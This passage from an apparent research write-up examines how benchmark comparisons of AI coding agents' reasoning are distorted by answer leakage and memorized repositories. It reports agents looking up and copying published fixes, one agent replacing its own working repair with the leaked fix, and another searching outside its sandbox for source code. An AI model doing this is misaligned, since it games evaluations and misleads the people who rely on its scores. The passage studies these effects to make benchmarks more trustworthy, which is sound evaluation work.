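The server can also ignore a setting. When Liu and Han ran the Qwen models in Claude Code, it requested xhigh effort, but their server ignored the request. They confirmed this with a test prompt and found about as much reasoning per step as in OpenCode, which requested no particular effort. HY4-Preview's server turns thinking on whenever a request doesn't mention it, so a tester who left the setting out, expecting thinking to be off, would have compared two variants that both had thinking on.

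Even when a reasoning setting works, how much it increases reasoning varies widely between providers. The number of reasoning tokens a model wrote is therefore better evidence of what a test compared than the name of the setting.

### What a fair comparison must report

For readers to judge whether a gap comes from reasoning, testers need to report:

- the harness and its version, the tools it offered, and whether each variant worked in the message format it was trained on
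- the thinking or effort setting, and how many reasoning tokens each variant wrote per step
- the limits on response length, context, steps, time and money, and how many of each variant's runs reached them
- whether a run that reached a limit failed, continued or got another attempt, and how the benchmark scored correct work that broke a limit
- whether the harness kept, shortened or dropped earlier reasoning
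- the results of at least one rerun of each variant, and how many tasks only one of the variants solved

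## Leaked answers and familiar repositories

Even a fully reported comparison can mislead if the agent doesn't have to work out the answer. Most benchmark tasks come from bugs that the maintainers of public projects have already fixed. An agent may find the published fix during the run (answer leakage), or it may know the repository from its training. Either can raise its score, but this distorts a comparison between reasoning variants only if one variant benefits more than the other.

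### Looking up the fix

Sun and colleagues found that, in the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol read the published fix in the repository's history on 7 of the 44 tasks (15.9%) at low effort and on 33 (75.0%) at xhigh. In the corrected version, which blocks such lookups, Sol scored 59.1% at both effort levels, down from 61.4% at low (a difference of one task) and 77.3% at xhigh. Raising effort from low to xhigh therefore seemed to add 16 points in the original version but added nothing in the corrected one.

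At their highest effort level, all eight models scored 11.4 to 29.5 points lower in the corrected version. Five of the drops are statistically significant individually, and all eight scores would fall by chance less than 1% of the time.

Reading the published fix often doesn't change the result. On one Open Library task, Sol wrote a working repair without reasoning in 15 calls, for $0.19. At xhigh, it did the same work, then found the published fix, replaced its own file with it and submitted that, after 27 calls and for $1.00. Sol read 33 fixes at xhigh but solved only eight fewer tasks when it couldn't read them, so counting lookups greatly overstates their effect on the score.

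Copying the published fix is especially useful on a faulty task whose hidden tests reject other correct repairs, because the copy still passes. This may help explain how Kimi K3 scored 93.2% at max effort on the original version of the benchmark, despite its many broken tasks, but only 70.5% on the corrected one.

The corrected scores may slightly understate what agents can do at high effort. Sol still tried to look up answers online on 68.2% of the corrected tasks at xhigh effort, compared with 9.1% at low effort. These attempts used up steps and money even though the restrictions blocked them. A repository's history and the web also have legitimate uses, such as checking why someone wrote code a certain way.

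### Half of the gain from reasoning

The results at every effort level show how much the leak could distort a comparison between no reasoning and the most reasoning. The table shows how many of the 44 tasks the seven models with a "none" setting solved.

| Model | Original, none → highest | Gain | Corrected, none → highest | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23 → 37 | 14 | 18 → 25 | 7 |
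| GPT-5.6 Terra | 20 → 32 | 12 | 23 → 27 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 29 → 34 | 5 | 19 → 26 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 26 → 35 | 9 | 22 → 22 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 32 → 31 | −1 | 22 → 19 | −3 |
| Inkling | 28 → 29 | 1 | 19 → 24 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 23 → 37 | 14 | 25 → 32 | 7 |
| Total | 181 → 235 | 54 | 148 → 175 | 27 |

Seven models attempted 44 tasks each, for a total of 308 attempts per setting. The mean apparent gain from reasoning was 54/308, or 17.5 percentage points, in the original version. Closing the leak halved it to 27/308, or 8.8 points, in the corrected version.

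That estimate is uncertain because each model attempted each task only once at each setting. The gain shrank for five models but grew for Sol and Inkling. Treating the seven models as a random sample gives a 95% interval for the reduction of about −2 to 20 points, so the halving could be due to chance.

Scores without reasoning also fell, possibly because agents often take more steps when they can't reason, as Luna did, and so have more chances to come across the fix. The drop was 33 tasks in total, compared with 60 at the highest reasoning level.

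The distortion is much clearer in the comparison between each model's lowest and highest reasoning levels. This comparison includes Kimi K3, so it has 352 attempts per setting.

| Version | Lowest reasoning level | Highest level | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 185 (52.6%) | 276 (78.4%) | 25.9 points |
| Corrected | 177 (50.3%) | 206 (58.5%) | 8.2 points |

The correction hardly changed the total at the lowest reasoning level but cut it by 20 points at the highest. The gain from the lowest level to the highest shrank for all eight models, by a mean of about 8 to 27 points (95% interval). On this benchmark, the leak raised scores more at high effort than at low effort, but there is weaker evidence that it raised them more with reasoning than without it.

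### Other tests with the leak open and closed

*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, June 2026) reported similar results from Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own model, Composer 2.5. An AI auditor read 731 SWE-Bench Pro trajectories from Claude Opus 4.8 at max effort, without knowing which runs had passed. It judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the fix. With the history sealed and internet access restricted, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% and Composer 2.5's from 74.7% to 54.0%.

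Jain also ran several models on SWE-bench Multilingual at more than one effort level. Comparing each model's scores across effort levels shows how much of the gain from higher effort remained after Jain closed the leak.

| Model | Levels | Gain with leak open | Gain with leak closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | low → max | 11.7 | 7.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | low → max | 8.9 | 7.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | medium → xhigh | 2.5 | 0.2 |
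| GPT-5.4 | high → xhigh | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | high → max | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The gain from higher effort was larger with the leak open for four of the five models, though most of these differences are small enough to be chance. With the leak closed, Opus 4.7 and 4.8 still improved by about 8 points between low and max effort, so looking up answers doesn't explain all of the gain. None of these runs had thinking switched off.

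The clearest case comes from the Rails feature tickets. Kryukov and colleagues first recorded 22 successes in 60 runs (37%) for DeepSeek 4.1 Flash at max effort, which would have put it in second place. They then found that the agent had searched outside its sandbox for the application's source code in 22 of the 60 runs, including 14 of the 22 successful ones. When they blocked that access and repeated the test, the agent succeeded in 10 runs (17%).

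At default effort, the same model succeeded in 7 of 60 runs both before and after the change. The apparent gain from raising its effort therefore shrank from 25 points to 5. Kryukov and colleagues checked all 2,300 recorded runs and found no other model that had tried this, so the leak doesn't explain the gains of GPT-6 Astra or Luna on the same tickets.

Models also differ in how often they look up published fixes. Liu and Han discarded their early runs with web access because DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the published fix in 312 of 439 attempts. Claude models did so in 4 of 445. The DeepSeek and Qwen attempts that fetched the fix passed 96% of the time, compared with 71% for those that never used the network. The two groups may have involved different tasks, so the 25-point difference isn't a reliable measure of how much fetching the fix helped.

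A comparison between two separately trained models can therefore favour either one, depending on which is more likely to look things up. These discarded runs do not show whether thinking affects that tendency.

The prompt can matter as much as the model. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) ran all 731 public SWE-Bench Pro tasks five times per model, with and without the repository's later history. Removing that history lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 6.9 points, Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 3.7 and GPT-5.4's by 3.3, while other models' scores barely changed. Jain had found a drop of less than 1 point for Opus 4.6 on the same benchmark.

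The harnesses' instructions may explain the disagreement about Opus 4.6. Gupta and colleagues encouraged Claude models to make many tool calls because they had found this improved the balance between reasoning and action. Jain observed more lookups when the prompt told the agent to keep working without stopping. Whether prompted to or set to a higher effort level, an agent that explores for longer is more likely to come across the answer.

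When Gupta and colleagues told agents to inspect the history, Qwen3.6 27B scored 17 points higher than in the version without the leak, and Qwen3-Coder Next scored 21 points higher. Qwen3-Coder Next has no thinking mode, so an agent doesn't need a reasoning phase to exploit a leak.

Other benchmarks have had the same problem. *DistDebug-Bench* (2026), a test of diagnosing faults in distributed systems, flagged 28.3% of GPT-5.4's attempts because the model searched for the fix. After the researchers removed later changes from the history, the share fell to 1.1%. In *GameLogicBench* (2026), four of five configurations retrieved the original source code when they had open network access, and all four solved more repository tasks that way.

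Some evidence for reasoning should be largely free of this bias. The finding that two attempts at high effort solve more than two at low effort comes from DeepSWE, which uses original tasks, so there should be no published fix to find.

### Renaming a repository without changing what it does

Blocking access to the history and the web doesn't remove what a model learned in training. Django and the other projects in SWE-bench Verified are old and widely used, and their code, issues and fixes are public. A model may remember a particular fix, or it may know only where Django keeps its database code.

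Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tested how much agents depend on such knowledge by disguising the repositories. Their system, SchrodingerRepo, makes four changes:

- It rewords the issue.
- It renames the project's files, modules, classes and functions. QuerySet, for example, might become LedgerSuite.
- It reorders the definitions within the files that the published fix changes.
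- It rewrites the code around the fault in a different but equivalent way.

The agent sees only the new names, and a translator changes the names in its commands back to the real ones before running them. The researchers confirmed that the bug was still there after the code was reordered and rewritten, and that previously passing tests still passed.

| Model | Original | Renamed only | All four changes | Actions per task, original → all four |
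|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% | 20 → 33 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% | 11 → 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% | 46 → 100 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | not tested | 42.3% | 51 → 92 |

Solve rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. The largest drop, Gemini's, was measured on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage into training data, so it isn't comparable with the others. Renaming alone caused most or all of the drop for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek, and more than half of it for GPT-5.4-mini. Rewording the issue made little or no difference.

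On one Django task, the agent submitted the same repair in both versions of the repository but took 37 actions in the familiar one and 217 in the disguised one. The bug was that Django overwrote a user's method with one it generates automatically. In the familiar repository, the agent searched for the method's name in Django's database code and found the fault almost at once. In the disguised one, it first had to list directories, search the source and test files and work out what each part did.

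### How much of the drop is memory

Chen and colleagues also tested directly for memorization. They gave each model a task's identifier and a few pieces of the issue, without access to the repository, and gradually revealed more. Human experts checked whether the model produced details it had not yet seen. Every model did so on more than 65% of tasks, and every model recalled parts of the actual fix or its tests on more than 18% of tasks.

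The larger figure includes cases where a model only named the right file or function. A programmer who knows Django well could often do that without having seen the fix, so it is evidence of familiarity with the project. Recalling lines of the fix is much stronger evidence that the model had memorised the task.

The disguise could also lower scores by making the code harder to understand. For example, changing a database class's name from "Query" to "Ledger" replaces a helpful name with a misleading one. To test this, the researchers ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks created after its release. It solved 17.27% of them both with and without the disguise.

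This control is less conclusive than it looks. GPT-5.4-mini lost about a quarter of its successes on SWE-bench Verified, but the same proportional loss from the 17.27% score on the new tasks would be only about 4 points, or four or five tasks, which chance could easily hide. The number of actions is more informative, because it rose by 8% on the new tasks and by 76% on SWE-bench Verified. If the new names were mainly confusing, the increases should have been similar.

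Familiarity with the repositories therefore probably explains a good part of the drop. The experiment can't separate memory of a particular fix from general knowledge of the project. General knowledge of Django is legitimately useful to anyone who works on it, but it won't help with a company's private code.

### Which mode benefits from memory

Chen and colleagues ran each model at its default settings and didn't compare thinking on with thinking off, so their results can't show whether models rely more on familiarity in one mode than in the other. At those settings, the two GPT models wrote only about 110 to 140 output tokens per action, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote about 310. DeepSeek wrote the most and lost the fewest points, but the models differ in other ways, including their training data.

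A model uses the same weights with thinking on or off, so it has memorized the same answers in both modes. The bias depends on how well it can use those answers in each mode. Suppose a model recalls the fix for some tasks and has to work out the rest. It solves 30% of the rest with thinking off and 50% with thinking on, so the true benefit of thinking is 20 points. The table shows the measured benefit in three invented cases.

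| Share recalled, off / on | Score with thinking off | Score with thinking on | Measured benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% / 0% | 30% | 50% | 20 points |
| 40% / 40% | 58% | 70% | 12 points |
| 40% / 60% | 58% | 80% | 22 points |

Memorized answers could plausibly make the measured benefit of thinking too small or too large. If a model recalls answers equally well with and without thinking, the measured benefit is too small, because thinking can't improve the result on a task the model already remembers. If thinking helps the model recall more, for example by letting it write down what it remembers about a project until it arrives at the fix, the measured benefit can be too large.

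Some indirect evidence suggests that familiarity with a repository hides part of the benefit of high effort. More than 80% of the extra actions in the disguised repositories involved finding and examining code. Most of the additional actions Claude Opus 4.8 took at xhigh effort also involved exploring and reading. A model already familiar with a repository's layout doesn't need to do much of that work, so higher effort might help more in an unfamiliar repository than on SWE-bench Verified.

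On leaderboards that compare separately trained models, a newer model's training data may contain more discussions of the benchmark and more copies of its fixes. A reasoning model could therefore beat an older chat model partly because its training data is more recent.

To determine the direction of the bias for a given model, researchers could run it with thinking on and off in both the original and the disguised repositories, with no access to the published fixes. If thinking helped more in the disguised repositories, familiarity had been reducing its measured benefit. If it helped less, the model had been relying more on familiarity when thinking was on. The test would need several hundred tasks and repeated runs, because it compares two differences, each with its own margin of error.
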